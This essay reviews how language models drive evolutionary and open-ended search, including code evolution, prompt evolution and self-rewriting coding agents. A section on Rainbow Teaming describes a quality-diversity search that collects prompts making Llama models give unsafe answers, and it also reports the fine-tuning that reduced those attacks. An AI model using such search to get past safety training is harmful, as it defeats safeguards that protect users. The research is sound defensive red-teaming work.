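Researchers never agreed on how to measure progress. *Exploring Flow-Lenia Universes with a Curiosity-driven AI Scientist* (2025) lists measures based on evolutionary activity, diversity and complexity, and how far a system's output can be compressed. *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025) still found no full consensus on what open-ended evolution is. A laboratory could estimate how far a language model's loss would fall if it spent ten times as much on the model, but it had no comparable forecast for running POET ten times as long. Evidence from the original version of POET suggested that the extra computation would be wasted.

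Systems can also exploit whatever measure researchers choose. In *OMNI*, Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) called the inability to quantify which tasks are interesting an "Achilles Heel" of the field. An agent rewarded for novelty can produce endless trivial variations that each count as new, such as rearranging the cutlery.

Richer worlds could keep systems from running out of things to do, but people had to build those worlds. In XLand, they had to program every type of object and physical interaction, and the agent could not learn anything that the world left out. Clune observed that no amount of practice at virtual football will teach an agent to write poetry. *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution* (2019) concluded that artificial-life models, which simulate evolving worlds, remained far less open-ended than biology.

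Pretraining drew its variety from text that people had already written for their own reasons. GPT-3 learned from about 300 billion tokens of this text, which described an enormous range of problems and solutions. A developer who wanted a system with many skills could collect more text instead of designing a world in which those skills might emerge.

Pretraining also gave open-endedness researchers a way to judge which tasks were interesting, which they had lacked. OMNI used a language model to help choose which tasks an agent should practise next. In Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of the game Minecraft, Zhang and colleagues mixed 15 worthwhile tasks with 90 boring ones and 1,023 extremely difficult ones. Given a list of what the agent could already do, GPT-3 marked the remaining tasks as interesting or boring, and the software made the boring ones a thousand times less likely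 to come up. The agent learned more than agents trained on tasks chosen at random or by recent rate of improvement.

This was an easy test of judgement, because most of the boring tasks were repeats, such as collecting two pieces of wood instead of one. *OMNI-EPIC* (2024) went further. It had a language model write the code for new environments, then compare each new task with the most similar ones in an archive to decide whether it was interesting enough to keep.

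### Two readings of "The Bitter Lesson"

In March 2019, two months after POET appeared, the RL researcher Rich Sutton published *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), a short essay that people have since used to defend both sides. He argued that methods that make good use of growing computing power eventually beat methods built on human knowledge. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words and sounds in a 1970s competition. In 1997, a chess program defeated the world champion, Garry Kasparov, through massive search rather than human understanding of the game. Computer vision later gave up hand-designed features for deep learning.

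People usually read the bitter lesson as saying that developers should scale up. Econlib's *learning the bitter lesson in 2026* describes scaling as making models larger and training them on more data with more computation. GPT-3 fits this reading well because it used a general architecture and learned the details of grammar and facts.

Clune read Sutton's essay as support for AI-generating algorithms, and the text gives some grounds for this. Sutton gives equal weight to search and learning, the two methods he says seem to scale without limit. He ends by asking for agents that can discover as people do, "not which contain what we have discovered". A model trained on human writing contains much of what people have discovered, though defenders of scaling can answer that no engineer put it there by hand.

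Sutton's test was whether a method keeps improving as computation grows, and language models passed it much more clearly than open-ended systems did. The original POET failed because its designers had built in a short list of obstacle types, the kind of human knowledge Sutton warned against. Enhanced POET, which removed that list, lasted longer. Sutton's praise of search also supports evolution less than it might seem, because chess and Go programs search through legal moves in a game with fixed rules and a clear winner. Searching through billions of weights using only scores is much harder.

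### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

At OpenAI, Stanley led an open-endedness team, and the former Uber researchers began using language models to write the variations in an evolutionary search. They soon left. The title page of OMNI, which appeared in June 2023, lists Stanley at Maven, a social network he had co-founded, Lehman at the residency programme Stochastic Labs, and Clune at the University of British Columbia.

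Google DeepMind had an open-endedness team led by Tim Rocktäschel, who co-wrote the 2024 paper defining the term. The paper argued that scaling on passively collected data would soon plateau, and that language models and open-ended search would work best together, with the models generating variations and estimating which ones people would find interesting. Several of its co-authors also worked on Genie, a network that learned from videos of games to generate new playable worlds, which engineers could then avoid building by hand. Companies founded on open-endedness followed in 2026.

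## 2022 to 2026: language models write the mutations in code search

Genetic programming, the branch of evolutionary computation that evolves computer programs, had struggled for decades because random changes nearly always break code. A small change to a neural network's weights usually changes its output only a little, but one wrong character can stop a program from running, and an improvement often needs several edits that only work together. Researchers designed special languages in which random edits had a reasonable chance of working, but these languages also limited what evolution could build.

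### Mutations that make sense

The former Uber researchers at OpenAI tried replacing the random edits with a language model's suggestions. In *Evolution through Large Models*, Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2022) first measured how hard it was to repair a function that adds four bits and returns the remainder after division by two. They put in up to five bugs, misnaming each of the four variables in turn and then changing the two to a three, and tested whether a single mutation could fix them all. The success rate of random edits fell exponentially with the number of bugs, and none of 100,000 attempts fixed all five. As a hypothetical example, if one random edit in 50 repaired a particular bug, one in 2,500 would repair two at once, and about one in 300 million would repair five.

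Their language model had 300 million weights and had learned from changes that programmers made to code on GitHub. Each training example contained a file, the programmer's short description of a change, and the change itself. Given the buggy function and a description, the model proposed a plausible edit, and it could fix all five bugs in one step. Its success rate did not drop as the number of misnamed variables grew, but it did drop when a fifth bug of a different kind was added. Larger general-purpose models from OpenAI did better on the same test.

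In the main experiment, the model mutated Python programs that build two-dimensional walking robots, and MAP-Elites selected which programs to keep. The search began with one mediocre hand-designed robot and produced hundreds of thousands of working programs for a task that was not in the model's training data. *Language Model Crossover* (2023) showed that the model doesn't need training on edits. The prompt contained several existing programs, and the model continued with a similar one that mixed their features, much as crossover does.

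Lehman and colleagues argued that evolution is still useful even though language models can write programs directly. In their view, a model has little to offer on problems far from its training data, while evolution can in principle search anywhere. They argued that combining the two would produce programs that neither could find alone.

### One cycle of FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind built the best-known systems of this kind. In 2023, Romera-Paredes and colleagues introduced FunSearch, which found new constructions in combinatorics and a new rule for packing items into bins as they arrive. It evolved one short Python function at a time, usually 20 lines or fewer, and needed millions of samples from a small language model. Its successor, AlphaEvolve, followed in May 2025. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) report that it could change hundreds of lines of code in any programming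 language and needed only thousands of samples.

Both systems repeat the same cycle. In AlphaEvolve, a person first supplies a working program, however crude, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluator that returns one or more scores. Novikov and colleagues illustrate the cycle with a program that trains an image classifier:

1. The software draws a parent from the archive, along with a few other past programs as inspiration. The parent here classifies 86.2 per cent of test images correctly, and an earlier program managed 79.6 per cent.
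2. It assembles a prompt from these programs, their scores and instructions to suggest an improvement. Users can add equations, research papers or other background.
3. A language model replies with an edit, in the form of a passage to find and the text to replace it with. In the example, it adds layers to the network and switches to a different optimizer.
4. The evaluator runs the new program and scores it. To save computation, it can start with easy tests and give the harder ones only to programs that pass.
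5. The software stores the program and its scores in the archive, where it may become a parent later.

The archive has to balance program quality against variety. FunSearch divided its programs into "islands", populations that evolved independently, and periodically replaced the programs on the worst islands with copies from the better ones. AlphaEvolve's archive combines islands with MAP-Elites, and *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) gives program length and complexity as examples of the features that define its cells.

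Users also choose whether the program states an answer outright, constructs one from a rule, or searches for one. To find faster ways of multiplying matrices, AlphaEvolve evolved a program that searches by gradient descent. Evolution improved the method and gradient descent set the numerical values, as in AutoML-Zero and architecture search.

AlphaEvolve still requires a lot of work from its users. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months working out which constraints and scores would steer it to valid solutions.

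### Results in mathematics and at Google

AlphaEvolve's most famous result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method. Google DeepMind's announcement of the system, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), also reports tests on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. AlphaEvolve matched the best known answer in about 75 per cent of them and improved on it in about 20 per cent. In 11 dimensions, for instance, it set a record by arranging 593 spheres so that they all touch a central one without overlapping.

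Google also used AlphaEvolve on its own systems. A rule it found for assigning jobs to machines recovers an average of 0.7 per cent of the company's worldwide computing capacity, and had been in use for over a year by the time of the announcement. The rule is readable code, so engineers can inspect and debug it. AlphaEvolve also sped up one of the matrix operations used to train Google's Gemini models by 23 per cent, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1 per cent. Gemini models write AlphaEvolve's mutations, so the system slightly sped up the training of the family of models it uses.

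*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), by Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and Wagner, extended the mathematical work to 67 problems. Google then made AlphaEvolve available to selected customers (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025), and to all its cloud customers in July 2026. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) lists further results. Engineers built one of the system's circuit designs into the company's next AI chip. AlphaEvolve also achieved a 20 per cent reduction in the extra data that Google's Spanner database writes to storage, and it cut errors in a model that corrects DNA sequencing by 30 per cent. On a problem in running electricity grids, it raised the share of cases in which a trained network finds a workable solution from 14 per cent to over 88 per cent.

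These figures compare AlphaEvolve's programs with what came before, so they show that a language model paired with an automatic evaluator can improve code that experts have already worked on. They do not show how much the archive and selection contribute, since the same model might have done as well without them by trying many times. In tests by Novikov and colleagues, AlphaEvolve improved as its language model did, whereas FunSearch had gained nothing from larger models. A growing share of the system's ability may therefore come from the model.

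### Cheaper searches

AlphaEvolve is closed, so outside researchers built their own versions, including the open-source OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, from the Japanese company Sakana AI. ShinkaEvolve tries to find good programs with fewer samples. It rejects new programs that are too similar to old ones before evaluating them, chooses parents more carefully, and learns during the run which of several language models produces the most useful edits. It needed about 150 samples to reach a record at packing 26 circles of different sizes into a square, and the run cost roughly $12.

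*CodeEvolve* (2025) describes another open system, which matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on 5 of 9 problems. It beat OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve on 6 of 9 when all three had the same budget. All these systems keep an archive, so these comparisons don't show whether an archive helps.

### Sampling without selection

Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, tested that directly by comparing ShinkaEvolve with two very simple methods on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems. If anything, they had a stake in ShinkaEvolve's success, since Risi works at Sakana AI and Gideoni did part of the work as an intern there. One-shot sampling asks a model for many independent programs and keeps the best. Sequential sampling asks for a batch, shows the model a random few of the programs that ran without errors, asks for another batch, and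 repeats. These programs form a population of sorts, but good ones are no more likely than bad ones to appear in the next prompt.

Each method could spend $20 per problem. The table shows four of the nine problems, and higher scores are better on all four.

| Problem | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | One-shot sampling | Sequential sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle packing | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
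| Heilbronn triangles | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Sums and differences of sets | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Touching spheres in 11 dimensions | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |

Sequential sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six of the nine problems and AlphaEvolve on four. One-shot sampling did so on four and two, respectively. Sequential sampling's four results against AlphaEvolve were all ties or wins by less than 0.002 per cent, on problems where several methods seem to have reached the same limit. AlphaEvolve was ahead on the other five, by a wide margin on the spheres, though it probably had a much larger budget and more expert hints. Gideoni and colleagues had the budget for only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, so luck may have affected individual results.

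They also found that hints in the prompt can make a search look better than it is. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for circle packing includes expert advice, such as placing circles in the corners. ShinkaEvolve reached its published record in all three runs with this advice and in one of three without it.

Restating a problem helped even more. On one problem, where lower is better, AlphaEvolve and all the other methods had improved the record from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then reformulated the problem so that programs could search a wider class of functions, and every method reached 0.3482, an improvement about 20 times as large. The reformulation came from people, since none of the searches alters its own problem statement.

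### Equal budgets, counted in tokens

Contest programming offers a larger test, because a program's score usually improves gradually. In one contest, entrants write a program that plans a patrol route for a camera car. *Is Evolution Worth Its Tokens?* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) used 40 such problems and gave each method 600,000 tokens per problem, including prompt tokens, or about $4 worth of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each search could use the results on five public test cases, and hidden cases determined the final score.

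In the best method, independent refinement, a language model writes a program and tries to improve it for six turns using its scores and error messages, then starts again from the problem statement. Xu and colleagues also built FlashEvolve, which usually starts later attempts from the best program so far. They compared both methods with their own adaptation of ShinkaEvolve.

| Method | What the model works from | Programs tested per problem | Average score |
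|---|---|---|---|
| Independent refinement | The best and latest programs of a short attempt | 54 | 1,560 |
| FlashEvolve | The same, often starting from the overall best program | 41 | 1,542 |
| Sequential refinement | The best and latest programs of one long attempt | 36 | 1,458 |
| One-shot sampling | The problem statement alone | 96 | 1,426 |
| ShinkaEvolve port | A parent and other programs from the archive | 27 | 1,402 |

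Independent refinement scored 158 points more than the ShinkaEvolve port. In a separate batch, it beat a port of OpenEvolve by about 200 points.

Part of the reason is that the archive used many tokens. Past programs made up nearly half of each of the port's prompts, and a fifth of its requests for a new program produced nothing it could test. The port used about 22,000 tokens for each program it tested, compared with about 6,000 for one-shot sampling. But token use cannot be the whole explanation, because one-shot sampling tested 96 programs and still finished far behind refinement. The port also gained less from each program. When Xu and colleagues doubled its budget, it tested 47 programs and still scored 108 points less than FlashEvolve did with the original budget and 39 programs.

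Refinement gets more from each program partly because the model gets feedback on why a program failed, whereas an ordinary evolutionary algorithm uses only the score. When Xu and colleagues limited this feedback to the total score and the number of test cases passed, independent refinement fully repaired 36 per cent of partly failing programs on the next turn, down from 52 per cent.

However, refinement varies a program, scores the result and continues from the better version, which is an evolutionary algorithm with one parent and one child. Gideoni and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their baselines are also a form of code evolution. These experiments count against the archive, with its islands and its borrowing between programs. They also give little support to choosing the best parent across the whole search. In a test with five runs per method, starting from the overall best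 program raised the score by 41 points, but a difference of up to 47 could be due to chance.

### How far the equal-budget results reach

Defenders of archives can object that $4 is a tiny budget. An archive's benefits should come late, once a search has exhausted its obvious ideas, and AlphaEvolve uses thousands of samples. The port was still improving, gaining 54 points when its budget doubled. AlphaEvolve's users can also use around 100 hours of computing time to evaluate a single program. The number of programs then matters much more than the tokens in a prompt, and a long prompt is justified if it makes each program slightly better. But the contest results give no sign that longer prompts do this. When Xu and colleagues compared FlashEvolve and the port after the same number of programs, the two were about level at ten and FlashEvolve was ahead at twenty, although only 11 of the problems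 reached that point in every run.

The ports may also perform worse than the original systems. The ShinkaEvolve port used one language model instead of several and a cruder test of similarity between programs. It also had to write its own starting program from the same token budget, which took nearly half the tokens on one problem.

On 36 other optimization problems and ten newer contests, FlashEvolve still beat the port, but its lead over one-shot sampling was too small to rule out chance. Independent refinement scored slightly lower than one-shot sampling on the contests. The evidence that an archive wasted tokens at this budget is therefore fairly consistent, but the advantage of refining over sampling seems to depend on the problem.

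*AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) kept the archive but changed how the model uses it. Each island has its own AI agent, which remembers the whole search and can write and run experiments on a program before submitting it for scoring. On two scheduling and packing tasks, with three language models, the system beat both OpenEvolve and an identical version without the experiments, and reached their final quality with far fewer evaluations. The experiments clearly helped, but the comparison does not show whether the islands did, because every version had them.

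In *The Little Scientist*, Smith (2026) reports a case in which extra reasoning steps brought no lasting benefit. Smith built a system that made a language model state a hypothesis, predict the result, write code, test it and explain any surprise. The system produced a method for finding the short DNA patterns to which proteins bind that beat a standard tool. Smith then compared ten versions of the loop, most of them with parts removed, with the best of 15 independent attempts by the same model. Seven of the ten failed to beat the independent attempts, including the full system, which used seven to eight times as many tokens. The best version was given little more than the problem and its own last attempt. It lost its advantage on new data, where it and the best single attempt both scored about 0.88.

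Smith concluded that automated research is mostly sampling and selection, and that AlphaEvolve's designers were right to rely on populations. The first conclusion follows from the experiment, at least for one problem and one model (GLM-4.7), but the second doesn't, because none of the ten versions kept a population.

### Language models repeat themselves

Another argument for archives is that language models, though they seldom break a program, tend to make the same changes repeatedly. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) asked models to mutate a program 300 times in a row and accepted every valid result, so that selection could not affect the outcome. The programs, written in a small language made for the purpose, steered an agent around a grid. Gurkan and colleagues measured variety by counting distinct program structures, ignoring details such as the choice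 between left and right in an instruction.

The experiment used 50 wordings of the instruction, each with three starting programs. In 87 per cent of the 150 runs, the model produced fewer than 20 structures in 300 steps, and many runs ended up alternating between two programs. Random mutation, starting from the same programs, produced about 143 structures per run.

Small differences in prompt wording had large effects. Asking for "exploratory modifications" gave about 140 structures on average, while asking for "a small mutation" gave fewer than two. Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes produced only one structure in a whole run, while GPT-5 Mini with reasoning switched on produced as many as 225. The experiment used a toy language that models rarely see in training, which may exaggerate the problem, and programs with the same structure can still behave differently.

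Random mutation therefore breaks most programs but explores more widely than a language model, which breaks few. The model's narrow search is a reason to use archives and novelty checks, though starting afresh is a simpler way to get variety. When Xu and colleagues told the model to begin again with a substantially different algorithm, it changed to a new family of algorithms 86 per cent of the time, compared with 66 per cent when it continued from the best program. The added variety did not measurably raise scores.

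### Storing ideas instead of programs

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ExpEvolve*, argue that archives should store the ideas that make programs work, not just whole programs. Two programs can work because of the same idea but look quite different, so showing the model whole programs encourages it to make small changes to details. Their system looks for pairs of programs with very different scores and asks a language model what separates them. For example, the better program might finish by refining its solution with linear programming, a standard optimization method. If that feature predicts scores across the archive, the system adds it to a list of ideas. It then tells the model to add or remove particular ideas, favoring those that have worked more often.

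Chen and colleagues prove that this can save many evaluations. If a million possible programs had nothing in common, finding the best would take a number of evaluations proportional to a million. If 20 known features fully determined the score, the number would be proportional to 20 × ln(1,000,000), or about 276. Real programs are messier, and the system has to discover the features as it goes.

The ExpEvolve experiments covered 11 mathematical problems, with 200 programs per run and three runs per setting. ExpEvolve beat both sequential sampling and ShinkaEvolve in most settings. On a problem about Hadamard matrices, which are grids of ones and minus ones, it averaged 0.92, against 0.66 for sequential sampling and 0.65 for ShinkaEvolve. On four problems, sequential sampling needed 1.7 to 26.2 times as many evaluations as ExpEvolve. With larger batches, however, the two tied on three of the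 11 problems. The budget counted programs rather than tokens, so it left out the extra requests needed to find the ideas and label every program with them. ExpEvolve is the best evidence so far that a search can benefit from its own history, but nobody has yet tested it in a comparison like Xu and colleagues'.

### Training the model during the search

A search can also store what it has found in the language model's weights. Lehman and colleagues did an early version of this in 2022 by using gradient descent to train their model on edits that had worked, so that it would propose better ones. They also trained a new model on the evolved robots, then used reinforcement learning to teach it to design a robot for a given terrain.

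*Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul et al., 2026) took this further by training the model on a problem while it tries to solve it. What the model learns is then stored in its billions of weights rather than in a list of programs. The method loses one of the main practical advantages of code search, which is that it works with any language model, including those that developers can reach only over the internet and cannot retrain.

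### The mathematics results of autumn 2026

AI systems produced much bigger mathematical results in the autumn of 2026, but published descriptions give little reason to call the systems evolutionary. Live Science reported that about 10,000 OpenAI agents took 88 hours to solve a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow ("Why would you ruin your career?", September 2026). A search is evolutionary only if better-scoring candidates become the starting points for later ones, and using many agents does not ensure this. In October OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that the model had mostly received each problem in a single prompt ("New Math from OpenAI", October 2026), which is closer to one-shot sampling than to evolutionary search. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann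 hypothesis with Claude and described guiding the model's approach until near the end (Mowshowitz, "Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis", November 2026).

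## 2023 to 2026: evolving prompts and the agents built around a model

A language model's behaviour depends on the text it receives as well as on its weights. Developers put a prompt, a set of written instructions, in front of each request. Many also wrap the model in an agent, a program that lets it run commands, edit files and try again after a mistake. An evolutionary search can change the prompt or the agent without changing the weights, so, like code search, it works on models that a developer cannot retrain.

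Gradient descent adjusts numbers and cannot directly rewrite an English sentence or a Python file, so the alternatives to evolution here are writing prompts and tools by hand and using reinforcement learning (RL), which changes the model's weights but not the text.

### Promptbreeder evolves its own mutations

On GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems, Google's PaLM 2-L model got 60.5 per cent right with one of the best hand-designed prompts of 2023 and 83.9 per cent right with a prompt found by evolutionary search.

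Fernando, Banarse and colleagues (2023) ran that search at Google DeepMind and describe it in *Promptbreeder*. Its population has 50 units. Each unit contains two task-prompts, which the model follows in turn to answer a question, and a mutation-prompt, which is an instruction for rewriting task-prompts. The software pairs the units at random and scores each one on 100 questions from the training set. In each pair, a mutated copy of the better unit replaces the other. A run usually lasts 20 to 30 generations.

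To mutate a task-prompt, the software puts the mutation-prompt in front of it and sends both to the model. If the mutation-prompt begins "Say that instruction again in another way", the model returns a paraphrase, which becomes the new task-prompt. Promptbreeder mutates the mutation-prompts too. It puts "Please summarize and improve the following instruction:" in front of a mutation-prompt and replaces that mutation-prompt with the model's reply. It immediately applies the new mutation-prompt to the unit's task-prompt. It scores the mutation-prompt only indirectly, keeping it if the resulting unit wins its next contest.

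Another mutation lists the population from worst to best but labels the order as best to worst, because the model otherwise copied the last entry too closely. A different one lists the population without scores, because the model did not seem to interpret them correctly.

Promptbreeder beat the improved version of Plan-and-Solve, the strongest hand-designed method in the comparison, on seven of eight reasoning benchmarks. On GSM8K it also beat OPRO, an automatic method that used one fixed mutation instruction and scored 80.2 per cent with the prompt "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step". Promptbreeder's winning prompt was surprisingly simple, little more than the word "SOLUTION". When Fernando and colleagues switched off the parts of the system that rewrote its own instructions, one at a time, results got worse in nearly every case. The most valuable of these parts reworded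 the task description at the start of the run, so the evidence for evolving the mutation-prompts themselves is weaker than the overall result suggests.

The search also used many model calls. If the software scores every unit afresh in each generation, the model answers between 100,000 and 150,000 questions per run. Much of this computation goes into noisy comparisons. If two prompts have long-run accuracies of 80 and 84 per cent, and each is tested on a separate sample of 100 questions, the worse one scores higher about a quarter of the time.

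### GEPA: one edit, step by step

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) cut the number of runs to a few thousand by giving the model a reason for each change. It works on programs that call a language model at several points, each with its own prompt. The paper includes the starting and finished prompts for one such point, in a program that answers questions requiring facts from more than one document. The program searches with the user's question, summarises the results, and writes a second query to find what is missing. The starting prompt for the second query was "Given the fields question, summary_1, produce the fields query."

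One rule in the finished prompt deals with questions about the population of a region. We can reconstruct how GEPA would arrive at it:

1. **Run.** A question asks for the population of the Madeira archipelago. The first search returns a page about one small parish there. With so little instruction, the model writes a second query that rephrases the question, the search brings back similar pages, and the final answer is wrong.
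2. **Feedback.** The evaluator returns a score of 0 and a note that the program failed to find a document it needed.
3. **Diagnosis.** A language model reads the prompt, the full record of the run, the score and the note. It writes that the first search covered only one part of the region, and that the second query should ask about the region as a whole.
4. **Edit.** The model rewrites the prompt to include this rule, with "Madeira archipelago population in 2011" as an example of a good query.
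5. **Test.** The software runs the same small batch of questions with the new prompt. If the average score rises, the prompt joins the pool of candidates, and the software scores it on a separate validation set.

GEPA then has to choose which prompt to edit next. It keeps every prompt that is the best so far on at least one validation example, drops any that another prompt matches or beats everywhere, and favours those that lead on more examples. With invented scores:

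| Prompt | Example 1 | Example 2 | Example 3 | Example 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.65 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.55 |

GEPA would pick A three times in four and B once in four, and drop C. A search that always edited the prompt with the best average score would work only on A and never build on whatever lets B handle the fourth example. Agrawal and colleagues took the idea from MAP-Elites, replacing the cells of its grid with validation examples.

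### GEPA against reinforcement learning

The main experiment compared GEPA with GRPO, an RL method, for improving programs built on Qwen3 8B, an open model with about eight billion weights. GRPO had 24,000 runs per task.

| Task | Before | GRPO | GEPA | Runs used by GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-document questions (HotpotQA) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| Following detailed instructions (IFBench) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
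| Checking claims against documents (HoVer) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| Delegating without leaking private data (PUPA) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| Competition maths (AIME 2025) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| Mixed maths (LiveBench) | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 | 3,936 |

GEPA did better on five of the six tasks, using between a thirteenth and a third as many runs. The paper's summary gives a figure of up to 35 times fewer runs, but that counts only the 678 runs it took to find the best prompt on IFBench, not the rest of the search.

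The comparison is weaker evidence against RL than it appears, because GRPO had barely begun to learn either task. It slightly lowered the score on IFBench and gained only one point on HotpotQA. Agrawal and colleagues note that other projects use GRPO with up to hundreds of thousands of runs. In the main comparison, GRPO trained only a small set of added weights, though training all the weights gave a similar result. The run counts also leave out calls to the model that writes the diagnoses.

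GRPO won clearly on competition maths, although the gap is worth fewer than two of the test's 30 problems. One would expect RL to win there, because a sentence in a prompt can tell the model that the second search should cover the wider region, which it already knows how to do, but can't give it the skill to solve a hard problem in number theory.

Text can also be moved between models, whereas weights trained for one model are useless in another with a different design. Prompts that GEPA evolved for Qwen3 8B raised the average score of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini by 9 points with no further changes.

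### Why a diagnosis carries more than a score

A pass-or-fail score carries at most one bit of information, so 24,000 runs scored only this way give GRPO at most 24,000 bits, or three kilobytes, about the task. Each score also covers a whole run, which may contain thousands of tokens of reasoning and several searches, and does not show which step went wrong. RL has to find that step by comparing many runs that differ there.

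Reward functions often discard useful information that the evaluator produces. When a compiler reports that a variable on line 12 has the wrong type, for example, the reward function reduces the report to a 0. GEPA instead passes the error message to a model that learned from millions of programs what such errors mean and how people fix them. Much of GEPA's efficiency therefore comes from knowledge the model gained through gradient descent during pretraining, and a random mutation operator could not use the same messages. The model's diagnoses can be wrong, so GEPA still uses scores to decide which edits to keep.

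Agrawal and colleagues also tested whether the pool of candidates mattered. On four of the tasks, GEPA's selection rule raised the average from 48.8 to 61.3, while always editing the best prompt raised it to 54.9 and keeping the best four raised it to 54.0. This is better evidence for keeping varied candidates than Xu and colleagues' code searches on contest problems. The two results may be compatible, because a prompt has to work on many different questions and two prompts can each be right about different ones, whereas each contest search looked for one good program. Adding crossover to GEPA, by merging the prompts of two lineages, raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average by about a point and lowered Qwen3 8B's by more than two.

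### Rainbow Teaming: a grid of prompts that break a model

Agrawal and colleagues ran the same search in reverse, rewarding prompts that stated the task correctly but made GPT-5 Mini fail at competition maths. The search added irrelevant trivia about honey and the Nile, and accuracy fell from 76 to 10 per cent because the model ended most of its responses with the placeholder from the formatting instruction instead of an answer.

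Developers look for such weaknesses so they can fix them before release, a practice known in safety work as red teaming. Automatic red teaming tends to find one trick that works and repeat it, which is the problem that quality-diversity methods were designed to solve. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) therefore used a version of MAP-Elites to collect prompts that make a model give unsafe answers.

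The archive is a 10 × 10 grid. One axis is the kind of harm and the other is the style of the request, so a full grid holds 100 prompts, each with a different combination of the two. In each round, the software draws a stored prompt and picks a different cell as the target, favouring cells whose current prompt is weak. One language model rewrites the prompt to suit that cell, and the software discards rewrites that are too close to the original. The model under test then answers the new prompt, and a third model judges whether this answer is less safe than the one the cell's current prompt produces. If so, the new prompt replaces the current one.

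Samvelyan and colleagues changed MAP-Elites to choose the target cell before each rewrite, which stops the rewriting model from neglecting whole categories, as language models tend to do when they choose their own changes. They also compared two answers directly instead of scoring them on a fixed scale, where a search soon reaches the top score and further improvements no longer show.

After 2,000 rounds, about 92 per cent of the prompts in the archive worked against two of Meta's safety-trained Llama models, and about 98 per cent against two less guarded ones. The search did worse when it wrote every prompt from scratch or only rewrote prompts within their own cell, so successes in one category helped it find successes in another. Without the check for similarity, the success rate rose to 99 per cent but the prompts became much more alike. Other language models judged what counted as unsafe,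 and they agreed with people about 80 per cent of the time, roughly as often as two people agreed with each other.

More importantly, Samvelyan's team tested whether the collection could make a model safer. They built 15 archives against Llama 2-chat 7B and fine-tuned the model to refuse the prompts in 12 of them. On the 300 prompts in the other three, the attack success rate fell from 92 to 0.3 per cent, while the model's scores on maths and general knowledge barely changed. When they ran the search again on the fine-tuned model, the success rate reached 39 per cent. This is the more realistic measure of how the model would fare against an attacker who keeps searching, because the new search adapted to the fine-tuned model. The held-out prompts came from searches against the original model, so the 0.3 per cent figure overstates the protection.

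### The Darwin Gödel Machine

A prompt is only part of an agent. The surrounding program determines what tools the model has, how it views a file, and what happens after a failed attempt. Since a coding agent edits programs, it can in principle edit the program that surrounds its own model.

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI system that rewrites itself and tests each change. It is named after the Gödel machine, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical design for an AI that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) relies on tests instead. Jeff Clune was a senior author, and the system extends the ideas behind his AI-generating algorithms.

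The search starts with one simple agent, a language model with two tools. One runs commands and the other shows or overwrites whole files. The model's weights stay fixed throughout. Each of 80 rounds goes as follows:

1. The software picks a parent from the archive.
2. A second model, OpenAI's o1, reads the record of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement, in the form of a request to a programmer.
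3. The parent carries out the request on a copy of its own code.
4. The software tests the new agent on 10 coding tasks, and on more if it does well.
5. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, whatever its score.

An agent's chance of becoming a parent depends on its success rate, α, and on how many working children it already has, n:

weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

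An agent that solves half its tasks and has no children gets a weight of 0.5. Once it has four working children, the weight drops to 0.1. An agent that solves only a fifth of its tasks and has no children gets about 0.05, so it is unlikely to be chosen but never excluded.

On SWE-bench, which tests whether an agent can fix real bugs in Python projects, the share of tasks solved rose from 20 to 50 per cent. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, it rose from 14 to 38 per cent on the tasks that guided the search. The improvements were sensible engineering changes that let the agent view part of a file, replace a few lines at a time, make several attempts at a task, and have a model choose the best one. Its SWE-bench score was similar to that of the best human-designed open-source agent, but below those of the best commercial agents.

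The ablations show how the result depended on each part:

| Version | SWE-bench (%) | Polyglot (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0 | 14.0 |
| Full DGM | 50.0 | 38.0 |
| Always edits the highest-scoring agent | 39.7 | 30.0 |
| The starting agent makes all the edits | 39.0 | 28.0 |
| No archive; always edits the newest agent | 23.0 | 14.0 |

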